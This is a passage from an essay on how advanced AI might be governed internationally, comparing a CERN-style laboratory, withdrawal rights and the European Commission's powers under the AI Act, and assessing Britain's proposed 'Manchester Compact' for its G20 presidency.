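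In a laboratory governed like CERN, nine of the 25 member states could block the dismissal of an unpopular director, because dismissal would take 17 votes. CERN makes up for some of its distance from the public by being open. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to make its results generally available. A laboratory that built AGI could not safely publish everything, so it could not match this openness, which is the main thing CERN offers outsiders.

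Voters who cannot remove a director can still elect a government that withdraws, so the right to leave partly replaces the right to dismiss. But North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 and later built nuclear weapons. A state that left an AGI project might take researchers or a copy of the model, so the other members would have strong reasons to make leaving difficult. The exclusive project would have all the dangers of the custodian board, and its ban would also bind billions of people whose governments had never joined.

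The European Commission is the closest thing to a working international AI regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not license models before release. Europeans have some control over the Commission through the European Parliament, and in 1999 the Commission resigned when Parliament seemed ready to dismiss it. But Parliament can only dismiss the whole Commission, so members who objected to one decision about AI would also have to remove the commissioners in charge of trade and farming. Americans have no vote over the Commission, though a developer that changes a model to satisfy it may change the model for Americans too.

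### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get an international agreement without creating an authority. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

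Burnham makes a democratic case for the compact. According to Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, he argued in September that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI. In November he said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape its future, but not every G20 government fits that description.

The plan also shows how international agreements can strengthen ministers at the expense of parliaments, which is the first complaint about the EU that Follesdal and Hix list. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an agreement before it introduces its own AI law, although members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. If ministers settle the principles with other governments first, Parliament will find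 it harder to choose different ones. The government could avoid this by putting its negotiating position to a vote before the G20 meets.

Because the compact has no director, voters would have no new official to dismiss, and a government could presumably ignore it with few consequences. Its strength would depend on who signs. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks it needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

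At the time of an earlier G20 summit, Deccan Herald noted that the United States had rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control of AI. Under the American presidency, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) dealt with productivity, factories and economic growth. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its testers to other countries. Countries without their own testers could learn more about the models their citizens use, but they would rely on an institute that answers to British ministers.
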